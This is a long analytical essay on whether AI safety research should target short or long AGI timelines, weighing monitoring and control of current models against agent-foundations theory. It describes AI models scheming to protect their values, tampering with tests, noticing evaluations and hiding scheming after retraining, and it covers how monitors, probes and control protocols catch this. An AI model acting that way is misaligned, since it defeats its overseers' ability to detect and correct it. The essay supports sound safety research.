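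**Predictability.** Greenblatt and Delaney both argue that people can target their work better if timelines are short, because less will have changed. Forethought's scenarios suggest how much could change. If AI research is fully automated by the end of 2027, one of today's leading American companies will very probably have done it, and governments will have done little to prepare. By 2035, a Chinese company might be ahead, or today's methods might have reached their limits and caused a slump. By 2045, Forethought considers China and the United States about equally likely to lead.

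A researcher who prepares for 2027 knows roughly which companies would have to adopt the work. They may also know people there, since many in AI safety work at or with the leading companies. *Timelines to what?* argues that research aimed at longer timelines has two disadvantages: more people will have worked on the problem by then, and the researcher must speculate about a very different situation. It contrasts this with education, since a student taking a master's degree will also enter a more crowded field but can wait to see what the situation is before applying what they have learned.

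Greenblatt thinks short timelines are more dangerous and that most interventions do more good when the danger is greater. For example, a technique that removes a tenth of the risk of an AI takeover lowers it by four percentage points if the risk is 40%, but by only one if the risk is 10%. Greenblatt acknowledges that this argument depends on his views about the level of risk and about which interventions work best.

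The danger could be concentrated in short timelines. Delaney suggests, as an example, that half of all catastrophes might happen in the shortest fifth of timelines. This would be true if the risk were 20% in that fifth and 5% in the rest. Forethought also expects more risk on short timelines, mainly because a faster transition leaves less time to react. But it notes that AI that arrives soon will probably come from the current paradigm, which may be unusually safe.

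Greenblatt thinks that work for short timelines transfers better to long ones than the reverse, and he expects it to do little harm if AI arrives late. Timing alone gives him some support, since a result finished in 2028 would be available whether AI arrives then or in 2038, while one finished in 2038 would be too late for the earlier date. But he offers no evidence in his reply on how much of the earlier result would still apply in 2038.

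He also thinks people reason better about near events because they think about them more concretely. This is plausible, but probably the least important of his reasons.

In reply to the argument from neglectedness, Ord thinks that professionals who work on AI risk already hedge strongly against early arrival, and may even have started betting on it. He is unsure, since it is hard to know what everyone is working on. If he is right, short timelines are less neglected than the figures of 1, 3 and 10 suggest. Those figures reflect only how long the field has to work, not how much of its work is useful in each scenario.

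### Starting with short timelines and switching later

Delaney argues that plans for short timelines are easier to abandon than plans for long ones. This is an argument from *option value*, the benefit of keeping a choice open. A reader of the post concluded that people should do the work for short timelines now and the work for long timelines later, if there is still time.

The loss from working on current models first depends on how the delayed work produces its value. Suppose a theory needs 12 years of consecutive steps and is useless until someone completes it. A researcher who starts now finishes in year 12, and one who first spends three years on current models finishes in year 15. The delay loses the theory only if AI arrives between those dates, since neither researcher finishes in time if it arrives earlier and both do if it arrives later.

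Ord's cumulative probability of transformative AI rises from 20% by year 5 to 50% by year 12, or slightly more than four percentage points a year. It should rise more slowly after that because his distribution has a long tail, so the probability of arrival between years 12 and 15 is about 13% at most. That is lower than the 20% probability of arrival in the next five years, when only the work on current models would be ready.

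The case for working on current models first is weaker if each step of the theory is useful in its own right, because delaying the theory then loses three years of progress in every scenario where AI arrives late. It is also weaker when the delayed work compounds. Delaney gives community building as an example of work that can't be rushed at the end, and Forethought agrees that postponing all work aimed at long timelines has drawbacks.

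There is also the problem of knowing when to switch. Imagine that three years pass without transformative AI. If Ord's probability rises steadily between years 5 and 12, it reaches about 33% in year 8. He gives a 10% chance of arrival in the first three years, so after those years have passed uneventfully, the chance of arrival in the next five is

(0.33 − 0.10) / 0.90 ≈ 0.25.

This is higher than the 20% he gives today for the next five years. Unless the researcher has learned something else that lengthens their timelines, the case for short-timeline work will look slightly stronger, and they may put off theory again. The option to switch to theory has value only if someone eventually uses it, so the researcher could decide now what would prompt the switch, such as a particular date or a clear slowdown in AI progress.

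### What the work consists of

Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, which studies deceptive behaviour in AI models, wrote one of the more concrete plans for short timelines. In *What's the short timeline plan?* (2025), he imagines a company that expects to build AGI by 2027 and will carry out any safety plan he proposes, provided it delays the company by no more than three months.

Hobbhahn assumes that alignment researchers make no major breakthroughs and have only improved versions of today's tools. He also assumes that AGI comes from the current paradigm, with a lot of reinforcement learning and a few additions such as better memory. Under these assumptions, he sets two minimum goals for the company developing AGI. First, it must secure its model weights, the numbers that make up a trained network, before it has an AI that can replace a top researcher. Otherwise someone could steal the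 model, or the model could copy itself to outside computers. Second, the first AI that greatly speeds up alignment research must not be successfully *scheming*, meaning pursuing its own goals while hiding them from its developers. He hopes the company could then use this AI to do 100 years' worth of safety research in less than one.

| Priority | Area | Example of the work |
|---|---|---|
| Essential | Readable reasoning | Accept a doubling of ordinary running costs to keep a model's written reasoning honest and understandable |
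| Essential | Monitoring | Check a model's reasoning and actions for signs of scheming |
| Essential | Control | Build safeguards that still work if the model is scheming |
| Essential | Understanding scheming | Search 100 million real responses for related behaviour |
| Essential | Evaluations | Give models tempting opportunities to seek power |
| Essential | Security | Protect weights and research secrets from theft |
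| Important | Alignment training | Find out which goals current training methods produce |
| Important | Interpretability and oversight | Use the best current tools to detect bad behaviour in a leading model |
| Important | Transparency and culture | Agree in advance what evidence would make the company pause |

Most of this work is practical, and monitoring is a good example. Many current models write out their reasoning before they act, so a smaller, faster model can read that reasoning and flag suspicious plans. A developer can also use a *linear probe*, which multiplies each number in part of the network's internal activity by a fixed weight and adds up the results. A high total might indicate deception. The calculation takes so little computation that a company could run thousands of probes at once. It is harder to collect good examples, choose the weights and set thresholds that catch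 real cases without constant false alarms.

If models stop reasoning in a form people can read, Hobbhahn would rely mainly on control. Researchers would assume the worst about the model, have a red team look for ways it could cause harm, and design restrictions that keep it useful but safe.

He acknowledges that he has combined safeguards without knowing whether they fail in the same situations. If two monitors each miss 10% of dangerous actions and their failures are independent, both will miss only 1%. If they always fail together, the second monitor adds nothing. He would like researchers to measure how often safeguards fail together, which they could do on current models.

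The plan leaves room for more fundamental research, but Hobbhahn thinks it is too risky to work out the fundamentals first when AGI may be two or three years away. He is somewhat encouraged that training models on human and AI feedback has worked better than he expected in about 2020, and that the models have absorbed the values in that feedback more deeply than he expected. However, some models have absorbed these values so deeply that they will scheme to protect them.

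One reader of the plan pointed out that it assumes governments will not react in time, and suggested an alternative that includes showing officials dangerous capabilities and preparing proposals for them to use in an emergency. Another thought the plan included too little about alignment itself, because control could eventually fail and evaluations help only if companies stop deploying models that scheme.

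AI companies are planning along similar lines. Anthropic describes an approach called Bumpers, in which a developer looks for signs of misalignment in several ways and goes back to an earlier step of the process whenever it finds strong signs. The approach depends on two hypotheses about short timelines, that the signs are fairly likely to disappear after a reasonably small number of attempts and that a model without them is then very likely to be aligned. Anthropic is not certain of either, but the approach has already motivated major parts of its safety research.

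The claim that a model without warning signs is probably aligned seems the weaker of the two. Hobbhahn warns that punishing a model for scheming might only teach it to hide the scheming better, and repeated retraining could have the same effect. More work on detection would help show whether this happens, so even someone who doubts that Bumpers will succeed has a good reason to study current models.

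Google DeepMind's safety plan also assumes that the current paradigm will continue, and that timelines are uncertain. Samuel Albanie, who co-wrote the plan, discussed these assumptions with Filan (2025) in episode 45 of the podcast AXRP. The companies' plans make it easier to put work on current models into use. They are weaker evidence that the paradigm will last, since a company has to plan for the models it is building.

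### Whether an averted takeover is worth as much

Forethought's note on leverage tests a part of the argument that Greenblatt mentions only as a possible objection. Its authors, Mia Taylor and William MacAskill, divide the ways to improve the long-term future into two. Let *q* be the probability of avoiding an AI takeover and *V* the expected value of the future if people avoid it. Leaving aside the value of a future after a takeover, the expected value of the future is *qV*. Reducing the risk of takeover by Δ*q* adds

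Δ*q* × *V*,

while improving the future that follows by Δ*V* adds

*q* × Δ*V*.

The argument for short timelines usually concerns Δ*q*, the amount by which someone can reduce the risk, and leaves out *V*. Taylor and MacAskill each estimated *V* by judging the chance of getting past each of four further obstacles and multiplying those chances.

| Chance of success, Taylor / MacAskill | 2027 | 2035 | 2045 |
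|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 20 people do not seize nearly all power | 76% / 80.1% | 80% / 86.5% | 75% / 80.1% |
| No other global catastrophe | 97% / 98.5% | 96% / 97% | 95% / 95.5% |
| Enough people in power have good enough values | 57% / 16.0% | 65% / 19.5% | 55% / 13.7% |
| They reflect well and reach good compromises | 50% / 34.5% | 55% / 41.6% | 40% / 40.1% |
| **Value of the future, as published** | **0.21 / 0.044** | **0.27 / 0.068** | **0.14 / 0.043** |

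The percentages given earlier come from the bottom row. A future without takeover is worth more if AI research is fully automated by 2035 than by 2027 or 2045. According to Taylor, it is worth 1.29 times as much as with automation by 2027 and 1.93 times as much as with automation by 2045. MacAskill's ratios are 1.54 and 1.58. Taylor's published total for 2045 seems too low, however. Her four probabilities multiply to about 0.16, not 0.14, which would reduce 1.93 to about 1.75.

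Taylor and MacAskill disagree by a factor of about four or five about how good the future will be in 2027 and 2035, but this disagreement largely cancels out when they compare the two dates. Most of the advantage of 2035 over 2027 comes from the last two obstacles, reflection and compromise. The chance of avoiding an extreme seizure of power improves by only 5% in Taylor's estimates and 8% in MacAskill's, although less extreme concentrations of power also affect whose values count. The estimates for reflection and compromise are especially uncertain. If these chances are the same in both years, the advantage of 2035 falls to a factor of about 1.2 for Taylor and 1.3 for MacAskill.

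Forethought still thinks that experienced researchers and policymakers who can start immediately should probably focus on shorter timelines. To do as much good as reducing the risk of takeover by one percentage point on 2035 timelines, they would need to reduce it by about 1.3 to 1.5 points on 2027 timelines. Forethought finds it plausible that they can, because the field will be short of skilled people if AI arrives soon. If returns to effort are logarithmic and total effort is a third as large on the shorter timelines, an extra researcher would reduce the risk three times as much, well above the 1.3 to 1.5 times needed.

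Funders, by contrast, would struggle to spend tens of billions of dollars well if AI research becomes automated by 2027, because there may not be enough time to start new organisations and train researchers. With more time, they can expand programmes gradually. A slower transition might also let them pay for large amounts of safety research by human-level AI systems that people can still control. Their money can also grow in the meantime. Forethought estimates that the effective altruism community, the source of much AI safety funding, has historically grown by 10–25% a year. Eight more years at that rate would multiply its resources two to six times.

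These comparisons leave out the probability of each scenario. A researcher who thinks arrival around 2035 is twice as likely as arrival around 2027 would need to be about 2.6 to 3.1 times as effective in the 2027 scenario to prefer working on it. If neglectedness made their work three times as effective in that scenario, the two options would be roughly equal. The case for focusing on the earliest dates therefore depends on researchers' timelines, even if they accept everything Forethought says about leverage.

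Forethought tentatively favours timelines of more than ten years for work that improves the future after people have avoided a takeover. A takeover is less likely in those scenarios, so more of the improvements would matter. Greenblatt takes this objection more seriously than any other. He would give more weight to long timelines if he thought that a large share of people should work on improving the future and that such work had more leverage when AI arrives late. He currently rejects both claims, but is very uncertain.

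Taylor and MacAskill initially expected a better future on longer timelines, but changed their minds, partly because they had underestimated how much more influence China might have by then. They say that even a slightly different model could easily have put short timelines first, and they think the main lesson is that *V* needs to be considered at all.

In a January 2026 note, Forethought judged that work to reduce takeover risk had the most leverage if AI research became automated in 2 to 10 years, and that direct work should favour the earlier dates. The advice applies to research on both current models and general theory, since both aim to prevent a takeover. The earliest of those dates, the end of 2027, is now little more than a year away, so a project that takes three years to produce anything will miss it. To benefit from the extra leverage of the shortest timelines, a researcher would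 have to choose work that developers can start using within months, such as a better monitor or a test for hidden scheming.

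## The case for general theory when there is more time

A project that must produce useful results within months has almost no room for theory, and most people who defend general theory accept this. They argue that if AI takes ten or twenty years to arrive, the field may lack deep results that nobody can produce quickly, so someone has to start on them long before developers need them.

### Research that has to happen in order

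The best-known version of the argument comes from Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which was for years the main home of agent foundations. Soares separates alignment research that many people can do at once from research that has to go step by step, a property Ord calls serial depth. Observing how an existing AI system behaves is mostly the first kind, because many people can each examine a different part of it. Finding the right concepts for thinking about minds is mostly the second. Soares compares it to developing general relativity and to Alexander Grothendieck's rebuilding of algebraic geometry, and doubts that anyone could have done either without withdrawing for several years to rework the basic ideas.

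He also thinks fields tend to develop around slightly wrong concepts. The people who replace those concepts are often a new generation, trained well enough to understand the problem and young enough to look for another approach. If alignment has to replace its concepts this way three times, five years will not be enough, however many researchers join.

In Soares's toy example, alignment needs 25 years of sequential work and AGI is 26 years away. Bringing AGI forward by two years makes success impossible, even if the faster progress lets researchers complete 900 researcher-years of parallel work. Soares was answering AI developers who say that building more capable models helps alignment by giving researchers a real system to study.

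A simple formula shows why hiring can't replace an early start. If a theory needs *S* years of sequential work and *W* researcher-years of work that people can share, then *N* researchers finish it in

T = S + W/N.

Suppose *S* is 10 years and *W* is 50 researcher-years. Eight people, the number the field count above lists under agent foundations, would take a little over 16 years. Fifty people would take 11, and five hundred would still take just over 10.

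Nobody has measured *S* for alignment, and some people think it is small. A commenter on MIRI's January 2024 strategy update (MIRI, 2024) thought researchers might solve the technical problem within ten years, perhaps much sooner. The commenter estimated that only 10 to 20 people had ever tried original approaches, many of them with similar assumptions, and compared them to the physicists who spent decades looking for the ether. Einstein, Newton and Darwin each seemed to make their advances suddenly. The commenter therefore wanted more people working from different starting points.

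Researchers could do part of the theoretical work in parallel if they started from different assumptions. If each person has an independent 2% chance of finding the right concept, ten people have an 18% chance between them and a hundred have an 87% chance. But if they all start from the same wrong assumption, the extra ninety people add nothing.

The historical examples took longer than it seems, though. Darwin worked on natural selection for about twenty years before he published *On the Origin of Species*, and Einstein took a decade to get from special to general relativity. These examples support an early start, but not a figure as high as 25 years.

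Experiments also have steps that must happen in order. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* argues that it is implausible to assume that each doubling of the number of AI researchers will keep speeding up progress by the same proportion, even when the researchers are AI systems. The LessWrong version of the essay gives the sequential steps in experiments as one reason. So theory and work on current models differ in how much of the work is sequential, and a long series of experiments also benefits from an early start.

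### Manheim's defence of mathematical work

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, has said that timelines are too short for agent foundations to have much effect. David Manheim called this conclusion premature in a 2023 defence of mathematical AI safety, pointing out that it assumes policy will fail. If governments slow AI down, researchers have more time to find a solution, and if AI arrives very soon, every approach becomes less likely to work.

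Manheim also thinks theorists may still have time after human-level AI arrives, because oversight, limited deployment and today's alignment methods might keep systems near that level under control for a decade, or optimistically two. He doesn't expect these measures to work on superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at almost everything.

This could make a large difference to *f*, the chance that the work is ready in time. On Ord's distribution of arrival dates, a theory that needs 20 years has about a 40% chance of being ready before transformative AI, assuming the probability between year 12 and year 100 is spread evenly over the logarithm of time. If people can hold the situation steady for ten years after transformative AI arrives, the chance that the theory is ready in time rises to about 59%. But it is doubtful that they can, particularly on short timelines, where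 Forethought expects AI to improve fastest once AI research is automated.

Part of the concern about superintelligence is that evidence from current models may not apply to it. Jeremy Gillen, who works on agent foundations, argues that people who build AI, unlike most engineers, cannot reason precisely about situations they have never observed. A bridge designer can calculate whether a bridge will hold a load that no one has yet driven across it. A researcher who has retrained a model until it stops tampering with tests knows how that model behaves on those tests, but a much more capable model might find ways to tamper that the first one couldn't, or notice when someone is testing it.

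Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, makes a similar point about older models in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), where he compares studying the alignment risks of 2023's models to studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. He thinks this has changed because today's models can act coherently in the world and are capable of serious deception, and he calls them "an almost endless gold mine of insight". Someone who favours theory can agree about the models of 2023 and still ask whether today's models will look just as uninformative in 2035. Researchers can get partial evidence on this by checking how often fixes developed on one generation of models still work on the next.

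Logical induction, which Scott Garrabrant and colleagues at MIRI published in 2016, is an example of a durable result. It is a method for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has proved or disproved. The method guarantees that if traders could buy and sell bets at those probabilities, none with an efficiently computable strategy could make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount. The proof doesn't depend on how anyone trains AI, so a new training method cannot make it false. The result could still turn out to be useless to the people who build advanced AI.

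Manheim argues that theory is valuable even if AI arrives soon, because many experiments investigate problems that theorists identified years earlier. For example, *Risks from Learned Optimization* described in 2019 how training might produce the kind of scheming model that Hobbhahn's plan is meant to catch. However, the paper analysed learning systems fairly informally, so its influence is weaker evidence for the value of proofs about idealised agents.

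Finally, he argued that safety research on language models was no longer badly short of money, and that not everyone likely to do mathematical work would be equally good at machine learning. In the earlier worked example, work on current models was worth about four times as much as theory under the shorter timelines. That advantage disappears for a mathematician who would be more than four times as productive at theory.

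### The success curve

The more serious the danger, the more there is to gain by reducing it, but a very dangerous situation may also be one in which a little more research makes no difference. A logistic curve represents both effects. Let *x* measure progress on safety, and let the chance that AI goes well be

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)).

The gain from a small amount of further progress is the derivative, which is

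dp/dx = p(1 − p).

The chance of success multiplied by the chance of failure is 0.25 when success is 50% likely. When success is 5% or 95% likely, the product is 0.0475, about a fifth as much. One more step toward safety rarely decides the outcome in either case, because at 5% humanity is usually too far from safety for the step to be enough, and at 95% it would usually succeed without it.

The curve quantifies Delaney's advice to pessimists and optimists. For a pessimist who gives humanity a 5% chance if AI arrives soon and a 50% chance if it arrives late, a unit of progress is worth 5.3 times as much in the late scenario. An optimist who puts the chances at 50% and 95% should favour the early scenario by the same factor. Both accept the curve and think early arrival is more dangerous, but they disagree about how dangerous AI is overall.

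In a reply to Ord, Greenblatt argues that riskier scenarios offer more leverage. This holds if an intervention removes a fixed share of the risk, but not if the chance of success follows a logistic curve and success is unlikely.

| Chance of success | Gain from 0.1 units of progress, logistic curve | Gain from removing a tenth of the risk |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.5 points | 9.5 points |
| 20% | 1.6 points | 8 points |
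| 50% | 2.5 points | 5 points |
| 80% | 1.6 points | 2 points |
| 95% | 0.5 points | 0.5 points |

Both columns fall as the chance of success rises above 50%. Below 50% they move in opposite directions, so anyone who puts the chance that low has to decide which column better describes the work. A monitor that catches a tenth of otherwise fatal actions fits the right-hand column, while an early lemma in a theory that needs many more steps is closer to the logistic curve in the left-hand column.

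A unit of progress may also cost more when many people have already worked on the problem. If the odds of success rise as a power *k* of total effort *R*, then

dp/dR = k × p(1 − p) / R,

which combines the success curve with the 1/*R* rule from earlier. The pessimist's factor of 5.3 in favour of late arrival now has to compete with a factor of ten in total effort, and early arrival comes out ahead by about 1.9.

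The next table applies this to the worked example. The pessimist puts the chance of success at 5%, 20% and 50% in short, medium and long timelines, and the optimist at 50%, 80% and 95%. Each entry shows which project is worth more and by what factor.

| Probabilities (short, medium, long) | Without the success curve | Pessimist | Optimist |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30, 0.40, 0.30 | Current models, 4.1 | Current models, 1.9 | Current models, 6.6 |
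| 0.05, 0.25, 0.70 | Current models, 1.2 | Theory, 1.4 | Current models, 2.4 |

Pessimism more than halves the lead that work on current models has over theory under the first set of probabilities, and puts theory ahead under the second. Pessimism alone doesn't make theory the better choice for someone who thinks AI has a 30% chance of arriving within five years.

Some pessimists plan only for the futures in which humanity succeeds. *When you plan according to your AI timelines* estimates that in more than 80% of the worlds where people build aligned AGI, they will first have gained over five years through coordination or a deliberately limited AGI. Planning only for success is a reasonable shortcut if the chance of success, *p*, is low in every scenario, because *p*(1 − *p*) is then nearly the same as *p*. It misleads when success is almost certain in some scenarios, since those contain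 many of the good outcomes but leave little to improve.

### Objections to theory

One objection is that theorists have studied the wrong kind of AI. Critics discussing a fundraising appeal by MIRI (2025) cited a review by Clara Collier, who wrote that Yudkowsky's early work imagined hand-coded systems and that MIRI's main conclusions did not change when neural networks became dominant. Like Forethought, Collier thought training on human text might make a difference.

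A MIRI employee replied that the choice between hand-coded AI and neural networks had never mattered to the argument. On this view, any system powerful enough to end wars or greatly extend human life would be very hard to make safe, and neural networks make it harder because nobody designs their inner workings. The employee called the agent-foundations team "a slam dunk at the time" and said its ideas had become basic to discussions of agency in AI.

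This argument supports the claim that alignment is hard better than it supports any particular theory. Even if every powerful AI is dangerous, a theorem about an idealised agent helps only if real systems resemble that agent closely enough. Theorists could reduce the risk of a mismatch by studying learning systems in general, though their results would then apply to fewer kinds of AI.

Theory also gets little empirical feedback. Mathematicians can check a proof, but no proof can establish that a definition of "goal" captures what matters about a real AI system. Researchers may spend years on elegant results before they find out whether it does. Practical work can also take years to show that it has failed. In 2017 MIRI began a more engineering-heavy research programme, distinct from agent foundations, and Soares did not write that it had "largely failed" until the end of 2020. Theorists could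 partly remedy their lack of feedback by making predictions that others can test on today's models, as experimenters have done with scheming.

Theory also carries some risk of speeding up AI. Manheim thinks mathematical safety research is among the kinds least likely to do this, but one reader of his defence of it had kept several ideas private for over a year because they seemed useful for building more capable systems. Research on planning, search and decision-making has often helped both safety and capabilities. Soares thinks unusual research is less likely than mainstream research to shorten timelines, but could shorten them by more if it does. He wants a larger network of people working on agent foundations, provided they avoid publishing advances that would shorten timelines, but he is too pessimistic about the work to want everyone doing it.

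The most damaging objection to theory is that it will come too late, and theorists make this objection themselves. In *Resolution has a new Agent Foundations team*, Gillen writes that the team's research is unlikely to be very useful if superintelligence arrives soon, and that he thinks the same is true of most AI safety work.

### Why MIRI moved to policy

Lack of time also explains much of MIRI's change of direction. MIRI made agent foundations its main focus in 2013. After the 2017 programme failed, it spent two years looking for better plans. In 2023 it decided to prioritise policy and public communication over research.

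MIRI's strategy update gives two main reasons. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were more impressive than some staff had expected, and made it more plausible that people could build dangerous AGI with few or no new algorithms. Politicians and the public also took the risk of extinction more seriously than MIRI had expected. MIRI still thought policy was very unlikely to succeed, but considered every other plan even less likely to.

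MIRI polled most of its researchers in the autumn of 2023. Their median estimate of the time until AGI was 9 years, and the mean was 14.6, with one outlier at 52. If alignment needs anything like the 25 years of sequential work in Soares's toy example, 9 years is far too short.

Lisa Thiergart, a MIRI staff member, said in the update that she disagreed. She thought research was MIRI's greater advantage in the medium to long term, and wanted it to use its experience in agent foundations to develop theoretical frameworks for safety standards and regulation.

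In its *April 2024 Newsletter*, MIRI (2024) said it hoped for international agreements that would slow frontier AI "for a very long time". Two months later, MIRI (2024) announced that Garrabrant and the rest of the agent-foundations team would leave to work independently. Soares and Yudkowsky, who had sponsored the team, had lost confidence that such work would produce significant results "within the relevant timeframes". In December 2025, MIRI (2025) still supported a small amount of technical research alongside its communications and governance teams.

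MIRI's decision is evidence that *f* is low for theory, and it comes from people who knew the work well. But MIRI is also pessimistic about work on current models, so its decision isn't evidence that such work is better. In its update, MIRI says most of the field works on topics unrelated to the central difficulties or assumes those difficulties away.

Readers of the June announcement by MIRI (2024) noticed a tension. The benefit of a pause comes from what people do with the time, so why would an organisation campaigning for one drop research that the pause would make room for? A MIRI employee answered that it still sponsored some alignment research, but that its leaders did not have enough hope in agent foundations to keep supporting it. Another reader proposed that the goal should be to maximise

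delay × rate of insight.

If researchers gain two useful insights a year, a three-year delay gives them six more, but if they gain none, a delay of any length gives them nothing. This calculation leaves out other uses of a delay, such as preparing governments. Soares and Yudkowsky want to use it to enhance human intelligence, so that more capable people can solve the alignment problem. They think humanity should not attempt technical alignment at its present level of intelligence.

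Several former MIRI theorists have reunited at Resolution, an organisation that works on automating alignment research. Gillen's team there includes Garrabrant, Abram Demski, Sam Eisenstat and Kaarel Hänni, and its projects include a theory of concepts and better foundations for game theory. Gillen ranks work to delay superintelligence above technical safety research in general, but sees value in continuing to build the knowledge that alignment will need.

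### What a slowdown would add

People who doubt the value of theory when timelines are short often make an exception for an AI winter, when progress stalls, or a moratorium, when governments stop companies from building more powerful systems. Either would give theorists the extra years they need. During a moratorium, AI systems that people already trust might also do some of the theoretical work.

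Researchers could wait until the extra time is certain before starting long projects, but whether this works depends on how long the interruption lasts. If a theory needs *S* years of sequential work and the interruption lasts *M* years, researchers must have completed at least *S* − *M* years of that work beforehand to finish by the time it ends. A ten-year theory, for example, needs eight years of earlier progress if the interruption lasts two years, but none if it lasts ten. The long international halt that MIRI wants would therefore make it less urgent to begin theory now, while a short slowdown would mainly help researchers who had begun long before it.

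In his September essay, Amodei asks for a short delay. He thinks "even an extra year or two" to work on alignment before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* lists the work he would use the time for, including interpretability, testing and more careful operations at AI companies. All of this relies on having capable models to study, and Amodei thinks a pause in 2023 would have made little sense because such models didn't exist. But for a theorist with ten years of sequential work ahead, a year gained in 2023 would have been just as useful as a year gained now.

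To estimate what the extra time would add to a ten-year theory programme, suppose the slowdown moves every possible arrival date back by *d* years. The programme then finishes in time with probability

f = 1 − F(10 − d),

where F(*t*) is the chance that transformative AI would have arrived within *t* years without the slowdown. A steady rise between Ord's figures for years 5 and 12 gives F(10) = 0.41. If Greenblatt's forecast for the full automation of AI research is symmetrical in the logarithm of time, his F(10) is 0.75.

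| Delay | Chance of finishing, Ord | Chance of finishing, Greenblatt |
|---|---|---|
| None | 59% | 25% |
| One year | 63% | 28% |
| Two years | 67% | 32% |

If the formula's other terms stay the same, two extra years make the programme about 15% more valuable on Ord's figures and 30% more on Greenblatt's. The gain comes entirely from scenarios in which AI would otherwise have arrived in the programme's last two years.

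The result doesn't depend much on whether an unfinished theory is worthless. If each year of the programme contributes a tenth of its value, two more years raise the expected share completed before AI arrives from 80% to about 88% on Ord's figures, assuming his probabilities also rise steadily before year 5. But for a 25-year programme, two more years raise the chance of finishing by only about one and a half percentage points, because AI is less likely to arrive just before it ends.

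An extra two years would also help work on current models. By the same method, a three-year project's chance of finishing would rise from 90% to about 97%, a gain of nearly as many percentage points as for the ten-year theory. A slowdown of this length is therefore a weak reason to switch to theory. A ten-year halt starting now would raise the theory's chance of finishing to 100%, if ten years is enough to complete it.

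A delay of even one or two years may be hard to get. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that leaders of rival AI companies supported Amodei's proposal, but President Trump rejected a slowdown and China's *Global Times* called it an attempt to hold back Chinese AI. If the chance of a two-year delay is one in five, its expected benefit to the ten-year programme is less than two percentage points.

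Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, still calls a pause infeasible and undesirable, but proposes legislation with speed limits on AI that improves itself. As a first step, Anthropic will wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research on more capable ones. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers this wholly inadequate. He supposes that there might be six more generations of models between the start of rapid self-improvement and extremely dangerous AI. Six waits of 14 days come to 12 weeks. On Ord's figures, that would raise the ten-year programme's chance of finishing by about one percentage point, and only if Anthropic's competitors waited too.

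## The case that AI researchers will finish theory begun now

Vladimir_Nesov (2025), in *Short Timelines Don't Devalue Long Horizon Research*, expects AI systems to take up alignment research at some point, possibly soon, so theory begun now could be useful even if people don't have time to finish it. The objection that theory will come too late usually assumes that people have to do all of it. People can direct AI systems better in lines of research they already understand, because they can explain which problems are open, what others have tried and what a solution would look like. In less developed lines of research, they have to rely more on the AI's own judgement.

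A theory that people could not finish for decades may be worth starting even if AI arrives in a few years, because someone can give the unfinished version to an AI system to complete. Nesov applies this argument mainly to agent foundations and decision theory. The case for interpretability and control work depends on it less, since that work may be useful before the *handoff*, when AI systems take over most alignment research from humans. The argument does not require long timelines, but it does require some time between the handoff and transformative AI when people still influence what the AI systems study.

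### What an early start adds

In the formula for a project's value, Nesov's argument changes *f*, the chance that the work is ready in time, which no longer depends on human speed alone. Suppose a theory needs *S* years of sequential work at human speed. People work on it until a handoff *h* years from now, and AI systems then continue *k* times as fast. The theory is ready after

T = h + (S − h)/k

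years. If *S* is 20, *h* is 3 and *k* is 10, that is 4.7 years. On Ord's distribution, the theory then has an 81.5% chance of being ready before transformative AI, compared with about 40% if people do everything.

Almost none of this gain comes from starting now. If nobody works on the theory before the handoff, the AI systems need 2 years instead of 1.7, and the chance of finishing in time is still 80%. Three years of human work save less than four months, and they save even less if the AI systems are faster.

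The 80% is also generous. Lucas Teixeira, replying to Nesov's post, pointed out that the speed of alignment research matters relative to the speed of capabilities research. AI systems that make theory ten times faster will probably speed up capabilities research too, so a handoff in three years would make early arrival more likely than Ord's figures imply.

AI researchers could also make the total research effort enormous. This would weaken the case for starting early, because by the 1/*R* rule a human year of work would then add very little.

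An early start is therefore valuable mainly if it changes what the AI systems work on, which Ord would call course setting. Let *q*₁ be the chance that they pursue a line of research if people have already developed it, *q*₀ the chance that they pursue it anyway, and *r* the chance that they finish in time. The early work raises the chance of a finished theory by

(q₁ − q₀) × r.

If *q*₁ is 30%, *q*₀ is 10% and the AI systems have a 50% chance (*r*) of finishing whatever they start, the early work adds only 10 percentage points.

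The earlier worked example gave theory a 5% chance of being finished in time on short timelines. Under the first set of probabilities, raising this to 10% only reduces the value of work on current models from 4.1 times that of theory to 3.6 times. If the early work made the difference between no theory and a finished one in every short scenario, theory would be worth almost as much as work on current models, at 0.30 against 0.32. With the longer timelines in that example, the two are worth the same once the early work raises the chance of finishing theory in time on short timelines by about 48 percentage points.

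Charbel-Raphaël, another commenter, guessed that short timelines make long-horizon research about ten times less useful. The illustrative figures here show a similar drop, from a 90% chance that the theory is finished on long timelines to 10% on short ones. So someone can accept that AI systems might finish a theory and still think that short timelines greatly reduce the value of starting it.

He also doubted that current work in agent foundations points in the right direction. If it doesn't, giving it to AI researchers could entrench bad ideas and distract them from better ones. He suggested giving them less but better guidance, perhaps about methods and how to verify results. He also warned that theorists have an obvious motive to believe an argument that makes their work relevant on short timelines. That motive is a reason to examine the argument carefully, but not evidence that the argument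 is wrong.

### Who directs the AI researchers

The value of *q*₁ depends on who controls the AI systems. In the same discussion, Nikola Jurkovic argued that if the leaders of an AI company don't respect a line of research, their AI workforce probably won't pursue it. People who want AI to continue their work should therefore make that work credible and win wide agreement on how it would reduce risk. Jurkovic acknowledged that AI agents might recognize the value of an unpopular idea on their own and persuade the company to give them computing power for it.

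John Wentworth, who works on agent foundations, thought company leaders would matter much less, because no company had a lasting lead and outsiders could already use nearly the best models for their own research. Theorists would not need anyone's permission as long as one leading company kept selling access. He thought they should learn to use AI researchers productively instead of trying to convince the companies.

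Teixeira replied that the companies have far more computing power. He expected them to devote more of it to their own projects than to customers once AI can automate research. Wentworth doubted that every company would do so, or that computing power would limit alignment research much. Thane Ruthenis added that a company might withdraw its best models from public use if they were too helpful for cyberattacks, or if it could make more money by using them itself. If progress accelerated enough, a model 90 days behind the best one might trail it by as much as GPT-2 trailed GPT-4.

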